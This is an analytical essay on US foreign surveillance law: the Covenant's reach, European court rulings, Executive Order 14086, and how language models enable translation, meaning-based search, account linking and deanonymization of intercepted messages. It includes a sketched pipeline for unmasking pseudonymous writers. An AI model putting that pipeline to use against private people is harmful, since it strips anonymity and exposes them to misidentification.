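The claim about coercive power is true of Ana and Jonas, whom the US government cannot simply arrest in their own countries. It fails where a state both watches people and uses force against them. Irion cites the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyze millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel has soldiers in the West Bank and Gaza, so the example shows little about a clerk in São Paulo. It is closer to the position of people in Yemen, whose own government could hardly protect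 them from US drones. Milanovic notes that these drones have killed both a militant preacher and a ten-year-old child there.

### Where the Covenant applies

Much of the legal argument is about the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States ratified in 1992. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy or correspondence. Cole stresses that the article protects everyone, though its drafters could have limited it to citizens. But Article 2(1) obliges each state to respect and ensure the Covenant's rights "to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction".

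The United States reads the "and" to mean that a person must be both on its territory and under its jurisdiction. On this reading, Ana has no rights against it under the Covenant. *Testimony of John B. Bellinger III* (2014), a statement by a former State Department legal adviser, traces this reading to 1950. Eleanor Roosevelt, who led the American delegation, proposed adding "within its territory" so that states would not owe Covenant rights to people in countries they occupied. The drafters accepted the words by eight votes to two and later rejected attempts to remove them. The Obama administration reaffirmed the position in March 2014.

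Milanovic accepts that the American reading is probably the most natural grammatically, but thinks the text allows two others. First, "and" could cover a person who meets either condition, just as a guest offered milk and sugar may take only one. Second, the limit may apply only to the duty to *ensure* rights. The United States cannot ensure that Brazilians have privacy in Brazil, but it can *respect* their privacy by not intruding on it. He prefers a reading that suits the purpose of a human rights treaty, because under the American reading the Covenant would not have covered Auschwitz, which was in occupied Poland.

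Bellinger describes 64 years of consistency in the US position, while Milanovic finds that the government first stated it clearly in 1995. In a 2010 internal memorandum, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, urged the government to abandon it. Roosevelt's words are good evidence of what her delegation wanted, but weaker evidence of what the other states thought they were agreeing to.

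UN bodies have rejected the American reading. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, decided in 2004 that a state owes these rights to anyone within its "power or effective control", even abroad. The International Court of Justice held the same year that the Covenant can apply outside a state's territory. In 2014 the Committee told the United States that its surveillance must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality or location.

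Bellinger also argued that surveillance does not meet the Committee's test, because soldiers who occupy a town control its people, but nobody comes under American control by making a phone call. The law professor Peter Margulies argued in *The NSA in Global Perspective* (2014) that "virtual control" over a person's communications should be enough, though he would give governments considerable deference on security. Lubin points out that the US government stores and analyzes the data in its own facilities at home. That seems a stronger answer than stretching the idea of control over people, since the agency is on American soil even when Ana is abroad.

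Winning this argument would have limited effect, because the Committee cannot enforce its views. When the Senate approved the Covenant, it also declared that the main articles would not by themselves be enforceable in American courts. The Covenant bans only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Bellinger complained that no accepted test exists for deciding when foreign surveillance is arbitrary. Wittes (2013) had similarly objected to Cole that nobody could say what a worldwide right to privacy would require.

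### Two rulings in Europe

Germany once took a position close to the American one. According to Bellinger, in a case decided in 2006, it told the European Court of Human Rights that the European Convention on Human Rights did not cover its interception of Uruguayans' messages in Uruguay. Germany's law on its foreign intelligence service, the BND, later gave foreigners abroad much weaker protection than Germans. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreigners working abroad, challenged that law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

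On 19 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a challenge to foreign surveillance by the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. The court held that the German constitution binds all German state authority, including the BND, wherever its targets live. Foreigners abroad therefore have a right against the BND to the privacy of their communications, and foreign journalists have a right to press freedom. The court did not forbid bulk interception and accepted that protection abroad may differ from protection at home, but it required defined purposes, safeguards for journalists and their sources, limits on sharing, and independent control with court-like powers. Where necessary, lawmakers also had to regulate the use of algorithms, above all so that independent overseers could understand how they work.

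The old rules stayed in force until the end of 2021. Parliament then replaced them and set up an Independent Control Council, whose judicial arm consists of former senior judges and reviews surveillance measures. A journalist in Kabul now has rights that the BND must take into account, but the new law still treats Germans, other EU citizens and everyone else differently. The ruling gave foreigners legal standing and better oversight, but it probably did not greatly reduce how much the BND may collect, because the new law's cap on untargeted collection is high, at 30 percent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks.

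The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar question on 12 September 2023, in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*. Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian living in Berlin, suspected that British agencies had intercepted their communications. The British tribunal that hears such complaints had refused to examine theirs because it believed Britain owed no privacy obligations under the Convention to people outside the country. Britain had not raised this objection in the earlier challenge that became *Big Brother Watch*.

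The court held that any interference with the men's privacy happened in Britain, because British agencies would have intercepted, searched and examined their messages there. The government had argued that it happened where the men were. The court compared the case to searching someone's house while they are abroad. It then found a violation, because it had already condemned the British interception rules of the time in *Big Brother Watch*.

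The ruling removed the tribunal's reason for rejecting complaints from people overseas. It did not establish whether anyone had read either man's mail, and Parliament had already replaced the law in question. The court also did not need to decide what happens when an agency both intercepts and analyzes messages outside its own country.

Neither judgment binds the United States, but the European court's reasoning would help Ana, because an American company holds her email and American analysts search it, mostly on American soil. US appeals courts have focused instead on where the target is. Under the reasoning in *Wieder*, it would also matter where an AI model runs, so an agency that searched on servers at home could not avoid its obligations just because the people it searched for were abroad.

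### Irion's proposal for binding rules

Irion thinks states urgently need to agree on limits because AI lets agencies run intelligence operations on a very large scale. In March 2026 she called for binding multilateral rules that would make states respect privacy and the confidentiality of digital communications when they use AI. She would also narrow the national security exception in most international agreements to national defense, excluding wars of aggression.

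Deeks explains that states have seldom limited spying by treaty because intelligence is close to their core security interests, they cannot easily detect cheating, and serious negotiations might reveal what they can do. AI makes cheating even harder to detect, since an agency can run a new model on messages it already holds without leaving any sign outside its own computers. Posner's objection also applies, because the state with the strongest capability has the least to gain from a limit. In 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted a privacy resolution from Brazil and Germany without a vote, but only after the United States and its allies had softened it. The American representative said her government's view of the Covenant had not changed.

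Irion's demand that the EU secure Americans' safeguards for its own citizens' data would help Jonas but not Ana. On its own, it would repeat at the EU's border the distinction that Irion criticizes at the American one. Equal treatment with Americans would also protect people less when an agency searches stored data than when it chooses targets, because Americans' own protection is weaker in those searches. Irion's multilateral rules would cover Ana, but they are much harder to obtain.

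Deeks would begin with a small group of Western democracies, whose commitments need not take the form of a treaty. They would make their rules public, limit the reasons for collecting or searching data and how long they keep it, and review surveillance authorizations periodically. Where reasonable, they would ask the target's own country to act instead of spying there themselves, and a neutral body would approve or review surveillance. She would not expect them to extend these rules to China or Russia. *Towards Multilateral Standards for Surveillance Reform* also looked for common standards by comparing American law with that of several EU states.

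Lubin suspects that advocates who insist on identical rules for citizens and foreigners are losing the chance to win any real protection for foreigners. He would give foreigners a separate set of safeguards, with oversight and remedies, and let some of the rules be looser than those for people at home. That would disappoint anyone who thinks privacy should not depend on location. But the German court accepted a difference of this kind and still gave foreigners enforceable rights, which no one has obtained against the NSA under the Covenant.

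## What the 2022 executive order promises foreigners

Executive Order 14086, which President Joe Biden signed on 7 October 2022, comes closer than anything else in American law to the separate safeguards that Lubin wanted for foreigners. It grew out of a trade problem that arose when the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to US companies, largely because of American surveillance. Johnson and Liu (2022), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Signals Intelligence?*, trace the order to a commitment Biden made in March 2022, when the United States and the European Commission announced a replacement for that arrangement. Young (2022), in *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Executive Order*, writing as White House budget director, listed transatlantic data flows among the order's benefits and expected no effect on federal costs.

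The safeguards cover everyone, not only Europeans. In *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities*, Biden (2022) declared that all persons should be treated with "dignity and respect", whatever their nationality or place of residence. The order applies to collection under both Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, so it protects Ana's email whichever way the NSA obtains it.

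### Twelve permitted purposes

Agencies may collect signals intelligence only to pursue one or more of twelve objectives. They may use data collected in bulk for only six of these.

| Permitted purpose of collection | May agencies use bulk data for it? |
|---|---|
| Understanding foreign governments, militaries and political organizations, and bodies acting for them | No |
| Understanding foreign organizations that may threaten the United States or its allies | No |
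| Understanding global threats such as climate change, public health risks, political instability and "geographic rivalry" | No |
| Protecting against foreign military capabilities and activities | No |
| Protecting against terrorism and hostage-taking | Yes |
| Protecting against espionage, sabotage and assassination | Yes |
| Protecting against weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| Protecting against cyberattacks | Yes |
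| Protecting US and allied personnel | Yes |
| Protecting against transnational crime | Yes |
| Protecting elections, government property and US infrastructure | No |
| Improving the ability to collect or operate, in order to further another objective | No |

The twelve objectives exclude little that an intelligence agency would want to collect. A Brazilian opposition party is a "foreign-based political organization", so the NSA may read its mail to learn its intentions if the aim is to protect American or allied security. The last objective could allow surveillance of an engineer at a Brazilian phone company who is of interest only because their passwords would give access to the network.

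Ana's case falls under the objective on transnational crime. The wording is unclear about whether drug trafficking qualifies by itself or only when it relates to another objective, such as terrorism. The agencies presumably read it broadly, since they now collect under a certification for the drug trade. On that reading, the SOMALGET recordings in the Bahamas, which the NSA used to look for traffickers and smugglers, would also have had a permitted purpose.

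The order also bars agencies from collecting signals intelligence to suppress or burden dissent or the press, to suppress legitimate privacy interests or the right to a lawyer, or to disadvantage people because of ethnicity, race, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation or religion. They also may not collect trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The NSA could therefore read the order book of Ana's employer to track opioid precursors, but not to help a rival in Texas.

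All these bans depend on the agency's purpose, which makes them easy to satisfy. If the NSA reads a Berlin journalist's mail to learn what her sources in a ministry know, it is not trying to suppress the press, even if her sources stop talking to her when they find out. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, required specific safeguards for journalists and their sources. The NSA's reported proposal to discredit people it thought were radicalizing others is a harder case, because the agency would have been trying both to weaken their speech and to prevent terrorism, and the order has no rule for mixed purposes.

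Collection must have a permitted purpose and also advance a "validated intelligence priority". The Director of National Intelligence draws up the government's priorities. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Director's office then assesses whether each priority serves a listed objective, avoids the forbidden objectives and was set after considering everyone's privacy. If the Director disagrees with the assessment, the President must receive both views. In narrow circumstances, such as a sudden new need, the President or an agency head can set a priority without this process and apply its criteria only "to the extent feasible".

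The President can also add to either list of objectives in response to new threats. The Director must publish any addition unless the President decides that publication would endanger national security, so outsiders cannot know whether the lists are complete. There is no public sign that a President has added anything. The power matters most for the bulk list, because adding an objective such as "understanding foreign governments" would let agencies use bulk data for most ordinary intelligence work.

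### What "necessary" and "proportionate" mean

Under the order, an agency must determine, on a reasonable assessment of the relevant factors, that a specific collection activity is necessary to advance a validated priority. "Necessary" has a looser meaning here than in everyday English, because interception need not be the only way to get the information, and the agency may use it to confirm what it has learned elsewhere. The agency must consider less intrusive sources, including diplomatic and public ones, and prefer them where they are available, feasible and appropriate.

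If Brazil's customs service would hand over its export records when American diplomats asked, the NSA should prefer that to reading Ana's mail. But if officials suspected the records had been falsified, or just wanted a second source, the order would probably let them collect her mail too.

Collection must also be proportionate, so the agency must weigh the importance of the priority against the effect on the privacy of everyone concerned, regardless of nationality. It may consider how intrusive the collection is, how long it lasts, how much it is likely to contribute, how sensitive the data is, and the foreseeable consequences for "unintended third parties" such as Jonas. Section 702 requires no finding about him, so the order gives him some added protection, at least on paper.

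How much it adds depends on whether the agency assesses a single target or a whole "line of effort", and the agency may do either. If the NSA treats the supply of opioid precursors from South America as one line of effort, it can compare the danger of the drugs with the harm to privacy from the whole operation, without considering Ana or Jonas individually. The agencies make these judgments without needing a judge's approval in advance. The order requires a record of the factual basis for collection, but only "to the extent reasonable".

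It is debatable whether the two tests also govern analysis. The order's general principles require signals intelligence "activities" to be necessary and proportionate, and reading messages naturally counts as one. But the detailed rules meant to implement those principles apply the tests to collection and set different conditions for searching, keeping and sharing. If the tests cover only collection, an agency that had lawfully collected Jonas's messages would not have to consider whether it was proportionate for a model to summarize everything they reveal about him.

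### What counts as bulk collection

The order defines bulk collection as gathering a large volume of data, for technical or operational reasons, without using "discriminants" such as specific identifiers or selection terms. Agencies must give priority to targeted collection. They may collect in bulk only after determining that they cannot reasonably get the necessary information by targeting, and they must then use reasonable methods to limit what they collect.

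The definition classifies collection by how an agency picks out the data, so broad collection can count as targeted. If the NSA selected every message to or from the email domain of Ana's employer, it would collect the entire staff's mail. The collection would still be targeted, because a domain is an identifier and the definition doesn't limit how many people can share one. Congress anticipated this problem when it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and required selection terms that narrowed the request as far as reasonably practicable. The order's definition has no such requirement. An agency could even try to argue that Brazil's telephone country code is a selection term. The best reply would be that collection must still be "as tailored as feasible", but that is a general duty that an agency applies to itself.

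Copying everything in a foreign data center looks like a clear case of bulk collection, since the agency takes all the files and sorts them later. Choosing a commercial data center does not seem to count as discriminating, because the agency has not selected among the thousands of customers whose files are there. It is more plausible that the choice counts if the building holds only one defense ministry's files, because the whole collection then concerns a single target. The method of copying also matters, because the order covers only signals intelligence. If a spy working at the data center carries the drives out, the agency has obtained the files through a human source, which the order does not cover.

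Section 702 is not bulk collection, because analysts choose each of its 349,823 targets, and it would still not be bulk collection if it had a million. The program that recorded nearly all mobile calls in the Bahamas covered about 400,000 people, only slightly more than the number of people and groups that Section 702 now targets. Yet the order would restrict the use of the Bahamian recordings to six purposes and would not apply that restriction to Section 702 data.

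A defender of the definition can point out that under Section 702 somebody had to write down a reason for choosing each target, whereas in the Bahamas nobody had any reason to record most of the callers. That is a good reason to treat the two programs differently, but it concerns only the targets. Jonas and the other people who write to the targets are in the Section 702 database because the agency's method of collection caught them, which is much the same reason a Bahamian shopkeeper was in the Bahamas database.

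The rules on bulk collection also have an exception for targeted collection that temporarily uses data acquired without discriminants. To find one person's messages on an undersea cable, for instance, an agency may first have to copy a sample of the traffic and work out which channels carry them. The rules do not apply if the agency uses the data only for this initial technical phase, keeps it only for the short time that phase requires, and then deletes it. The exception is sensible in principle, because targeted collection from a cable would otherwise be very difficult. But the order sets no maximum number of days and leaves the agency to decide when the technical phase ends.

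### Searching, keeping and sharing

Agencies may search unevaluated bulk data only for the six purposes for which the order allows bulk collection, and only under procedures that "appropriately take into account" everyone's privacy. The order doesn't require an analyst to have a specific factual basis for each search, as the Section 702 rules do. It also doesn't require a supervisor's approval or a count of searches. An agency's own procedures may be stricter, but the agency can rewrite them. The 2022 order has no separate search rule for data that an agency collected with selectors under Executive Order 12333.

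The rules on keeping and sharing data go further, because they use the treatment of Americans as the standard. An agency may keep a foreigner's personal information only if it could keep comparable information about a US person, and for no longer. Data not yet evaluated is subject to the same temporary retention limits as Americans' data. Until an agency decides whether to keep it, staff may look at it only to make that decision or for authorized tasks such as testing, security and oversight.

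An agency may share a foreigner's information only if it is of a type that Executive Order 12333 lets agencies share about US persons. The same rule may still protect foreigners less, because one of those types is foreign intelligence, which Executive Order 12333 defines to include information about the activities of "foreign persons". Read literally, that definition might cover Ana's dinner plans simply because she is foreign, while an American's dinner plans are not normally foreign intelligence.

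The 2022 order partly closes this gap by forbidding agencies to share information solely because of a person's nationality or country of residence. An analyst who wants to report on Ana needs another reason, such as who her employer's customers are. The order does not specify how good the reason must be.

The order also lets agencies share information within the US government only if a trained official reasonably believes that the recipient will protect it and needs to know it. Before passing information to a foreign government, an agency must take account of the harm this could do to the person it concerns. The order forbids sharing information to get around its own rules. But it does not forbid the NSA from giving German officials information about Jonas that German law would have stopped them from collecting, which was one of Cole's worries about allies.

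These limits don't apply when agencies pass on information about a crime for law enforcement purposes, warn of threats to life, alert victims or share details of cyberattacks. Most of these exceptions are hard to object to, and warning a foreigner of a kidnapping plot helps the foreigner. The exception for crime is broader because it covers any crime, however minor. If Jonas's emails to Ana showed that he had cheated on his taxes, the order would not stop an agency from telling the police.

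### What changed from the 2014 directive

Much of this came from Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Barack Obama issued in January 2014 after Snowden's leaks. The directive recognized everyone's privacy interests regardless of nationality, defined bulk collection in almost the same words as the order, and limited the use of bulk data to six similar purposes. It also tied the keeping and sharing of foreigners' information to the rules for Americans and required collection to be "as tailored as feasible".

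Biden added the closed list of twelve objectives, the explicit tests of necessity and proportionality, and the complaints process. He also narrowed the exception for data acquired temporarily to facilitate targeted collection, adding conditions about the technical phase and deletion that Obama's 2014 directive lacked. These changes make the rules clearer and give a complainant more to rely on. They probably had much less effect on what the agencies collect. The agencies had applied Obama's rules for eight years, so few of their programs would have lacked a purpose on the new list.

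Biden revoked most of the 2014 directive but kept its scope, so his order covers only the kinds of activity that the directive did. Agency heads can issue classified or unclassified guidance on where that boundary lies, and the officials who decide foreigners' complaints must follow it. An agency could therefore secretly decide that a certain kind of interception falls outside the order, and those officials would have to accept its decision.

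### The staff review of 2025

The order gave each agency a year to rewrite its procedures and publish as much of them as secrecy allowed. ODNI released the new procedures in July 2023. The order also encouraged the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), to which Posner had submitted his statement, to check them against the safeguards. PCLOB's staff reported in September 2025 that the agencies had properly implemented the order, according to MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies* (2025).

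The staff issued the report because the board had only one member left, Beth Williams, a Republican. President Trump had pushed out its three Democrats earlier that year, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). When the staff published a favorable report on Section 702 in 2026, civil liberties groups questioned its validity. The same doubt applies to the 2025 review, though it does not show that the staff got anything wrong.

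The review that the order calls for is also limited, because it only compares agencies' written procedures with the order. It can show that the NSA has told its analysts to follow the rules, but not whether they do, how often agencies decide that interception is unnecessary, or whether a judge would find their decisions reasonable. Passing was also not very difficult, because much of the order is open-ended. A strict procedure for searching bulk data and a fairly lax one could both "appropriately take into account" privacy.

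The order also does not mention artificial intelligence or automated analysis, so an agency's procedures can be consistent with it without including any rule on what a language model may do with the data.

### An order that the President can revoke

The order's main weakness is that a President can revoke these safeguards without asking Congress or a court, because Congress did not enact any of them. The privacy group noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* on 29 June 2026 that Trump could change the order at any moment and that it does not bind the President. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended two earlier EU-US data arrangements.

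The second part of that claim may be more serious. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that Justice Department lawyers considered a President free to depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. In their view, doing so modifies or waives the order rather than violating it. If they are right, a President could secretly authorize an exception to the 2022 order without changing its published text. Foreigners also could not ask a court to enforce the order, because it creates no enforceable right beyond the complaints process, which is closed to Ana.

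The usual reply is that revoking the order would harm US businesses. The Data Privacy Framework, the 2023 arrangement that lets personal data flow from the EU to certified US companies, depends on the order's safeguards. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organizations were taking part in November 2026. Revoking the order would put their transfers at risk and invite complaints from large American companies.

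Events so far support this reply. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office in January 2025, but this one was still in force in early December 2026. PCLOB's *Events and Press* records that Williams met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, on 20 July 2026 to discuss the board's "continuing role" under the order. Duball reports that officials from both governments defended the framework at a conference in Europe in November.

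The threat of losing data flows works best against open revocation of the order, which the European Commission would notice immediately. It does little to prevent a secret exception or a gradual loosening of what agencies consider necessary, because the Commission would probably never learn of either. The Commission also has reason to overlook small changes, since European companies use the framework too.

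The order's survival also depends on the framework's. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has an appeal against the framework pending at the EU's highest court, and Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge. If either succeeds, the United States may strengthen the order to win a new agreement, as it did in 2022. But a President who sees no prospect of an agreement may revoke the order because it no longer brings any benefit. Ana would then lose the safeguards too, although the dispute was never about Brazilians' data.

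## What AI models change in the analysis of intercepted data

Most of the limits in Executive Order 14086 concern what agencies collect, keep and share. AI makes the biggest difference after collection and before sharing, when analysts find and interpret information in the data.

The best-known earlier tool for this is XKEYSCORE, an NSA system that The Guardian described in July 2013 from training slides leaked by Snowden. An analyst entered an email address or a broader description in a form, and the system searched internet traffic that the NSA had recently intercepted around the world. One slide gave the example of searching for a German speaker in Pakistan, so the agency could already search for people it did not know. But the software matched predefined features, such as an address, a language or a word, and a person had to read the results. It also kept most content for only three to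 five days because there was so much of it.

### From matching words to answering questions

Nobody can search a phone call until software or a person transcribes it. The Intercept reported in 2015, also from Snowden's documents, that the NSA was already making rough transcripts of calls, which analysts could search for keywords. A rough transcript helps an analyst find a call, but somebody who knows the language still has to listen to it.

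Suppose a driver for Ana's employer phones his brother and speaks Guaraní, an indigenous language of Paraguay and neighboring countries, mixed with Spanish, as many speakers do. The NSA presumably has few people who could follow the call. If a model can produce a usable English translation, the agency can read every Guaraní call it holds, and the driver loses a protection that came only from the shortage of analysts who know the language.

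Models also change how an analyst searches. A keyword search for "fentanyl" returns a hospital pharmacist's order and misses two traffickers who call the drug "white shirts". To search by meaning instead, software first runs every stored message through a model that turns it into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Training arranges these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The analyst's question goes through the same model, and the software compares the question *q* with each message *m*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

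cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

A value near 1 indicates a close match. The software ranks the messages by this score, and a language model reads the best matches and writes an answer. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of a question about who is organizing a protest. A model can find an organizer whose own messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone typing the person's name.

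Linking accounts used to depend on shared identifiers, such as a phone number that appeared in two databases. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that language models can also identify people by the substance and style of what they write. Suppose Jonas posts under a false name in a chemistry forum and mentions his Berlin suburb, a sailing accident and a daughter who plays the oboe. If his emails mention the same three things, a model can connect the two accounts even though they share no address or number.

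Once the accounts are together, a model can summarize them. Intelligence agencies could already reconstruct someone's routine from location records and phone logs, but they needed neatly categorized data. A language model can work with ordinary prose. An analyst would learn little from a canceled dinner, an email to a clinic or a question about sick pay alone, but could infer from a summary of all three that Jonas is seriously ill.

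An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that the results of one search shape the next. If an analyst asked who supplies a certain laboratory, the agent could search for the chemical, find Ana, search for her correspondents, find Jonas and go on to his other contacts. An analyst using XKEYSCORE could have followed the same trail, but would usually not have pursued people as marginal as Jonas because each step took time, whereas another search takes an agent almost no time or effort.

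### What US agencies have confirmed

American officials describe AI mainly as a way to cope with volume. David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Evaluating scattered pieces of information can now take days or weeks, and he expected analysts to do it much faster soon. His directorate collects intelligence as well as defending networks. He was speaking only in general terms about plans, however.

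A few weeks earlier the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said that it wanted "access to all the models", but he did not say which ones it was using, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" compliance with the law. The same article cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model to test US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. That work is hacking and network defense, so it is not evidence that the NSA uses Mythos to read intercepted mail.

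The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive had written in February that national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis. The CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT for public information, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

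None of these statements confirms that a US agency runs a language model over messages like Ana's. It would be surprising if none did, since the agencies have the messages and the models and say they struggle with the volume, but this is an inference that the public has little way to check. Just Security notes that if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has considered AI in the Section 702 program, its analysis is still classified.

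### The Israeli military's archive of phone calls

Much more is public about Unit 8200, the Israeli military's rough equivalent of the NSA, because some of its people talked to journalists. +972 Magazine's August 2025 article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, draws on eleven sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents.

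Israel's Unit 8200 had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it classed as suspects. Its commander then won Microsoft's support for a separate area within its Azure cloud platform, and the unit began storing the calls of millions of people in the West Bank and Gaza. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

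An archive that size is of little use without software to analyse it. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages, which it could cross-check with its targeting systems. One intelligence officer used Azure to find people giving each other directions. Unit 8200 also had its own smaller language models. Sources told +972 Magazine that these picked out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking". Commanders could read intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's linguists, and the sources said arrests became much more frequent.

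Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it searched the archive for an excuse. Israel had obtained these people's calls without suspecting most of them of anything, and the calls later became useful against them.

Microsoft's account changed as the reporting continued. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but confirmed that it supplied the defense ministry with AI translation. In September its president, Brad Smith (2025), announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, found evidence for "elements" of The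 Guardian's reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Davies and Abraham (2026) covered the report on 4 June in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*.

The investigators never looked at the military's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The company's findings therefore support the claim about the infrastructure but don't establish what the recordings contained or how officers used them. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's report. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

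The case is weak evidence about the NSA, because the NSA does not operate within a military occupation and because former American and British officials told +972 Magazine that Israel takes more risks with AI in intelligence than their countries do. It is better evidence for the argument that a shortage of staff had been protecting people. When storage and translation became cheap, Unit 8200 went from monitoring suspects to monitoring almost everyone.

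| Step | What is documented | What is inferred about US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and translating calls | Israeli use on intercepted calls; older NSA speech software | That the NSA now uses language models for this |
| Searching by meaning | Israeli use of AI to find patterns in intercepted text | That US analysts can question stored messages this way |
| Linking accounts by what people write | Experiments on online accounts | That agencies do it with intercepted messages |
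| Summarizing a person's life | US use of Claude for "intelligence analysis" | That the material includes intercepted messages |
| Agents that write their own searches | Experiments with agents that search the web | That agencies let agents search their databases |

### Identifying people from anonymous text

The best recent evidence on linking accounts comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a description of each user and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

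In a more controlled test that did not use the web, the researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarized each user's comments, an embedding search picked the hundred closest accounts, a cheap model chose the most likely match, and a stronger model rated its confidence in that match. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of the matches were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the people. An older method, which they adapted from a study linking anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 percent.

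Searching a larger pool was only somewhat harder. With 90 percent of its matches correct, the system found 68.3 percent of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2 percent in the full pool. The researchers extrapolated that it would find about 27 percent among 100 million accounts, but that is a guess well beyond what they tested. The amount of text mattered more. In another experiment, they split each film fan's Reddit posts into two profiles and tried to match them. The system matched 3.1 percent of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

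These figures probably overstate how easily an agency could identify someone who is hiding. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn give away more about themselves than people who are trying to stay anonymous. Every person in the main tests also had a true match in the pool. An agency looking for an unknown writer can't assume that, and if the writer is missing from its database, any match will be the wrong person.

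Other differences favor the agency. It holds private messages, which usually reveal more than forum posts, and it has metadata that the study lacked. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and other models from around the end of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken these. So it seems reasonable to expect that an agency could identify many pseudonymous writers cheaply but would sometimes identify the wrong person.

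### Less common languages

A model may not interpret the Guaraní-speaking driver's words accurately enough. *ChatGPT MT* (Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues, 2023) tested translation across 204 languages on a standard set of sentences. ChatGPT did about as well as conventional translation systems in some widely used languages but worse in 84.1 percent of the languages covered. The amount of text and other data in a language best predicted how well ChatGPT did, and it did especially badly in African languages. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current accuracy. But they still learn most from languages with a lot of text, so the cause of the gap remains.

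Transcribing speech can also introduce errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper on about 13,000 short recordings of English speakers, some with a language disorder. Roughly 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that no one had said, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more likely when the recordings had long pauses. If the rate were the same for intercepted calls, a million transcripts would include about 10,000 with invented speech, and an analyst who doesn't understand the language would have no easy way to notice.

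Translation errors had already affected Israeli targeting. An officer told the Associated Press that the Arabic word for the grip on a rocket launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". In one instance, software mistranslated it and the person checking the translation initially missed the mistake. People talking about payments could have ended up on target lists, but the officer happened to be there and caught the error.

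To improve accuracy, Unit 8200 set out to train its own large model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said that existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the unit has used it since. One source told +972 Magazine that a call asking someone to come outside a school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training. Any agency that wants better accuracy in a neglected language has the same reason to keep even trivial conversations in that language.

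### Reading ten million messages a day

Suppose an agency collects ten million messages a day and an analyst can read 500 in an eight-hour day, spending just under a minute on each. Reading them all would take 20,000 analysts every day, or 28,000 if each works five days a week. If each analyst's salary, office and clearance cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $4.2 billion a year.

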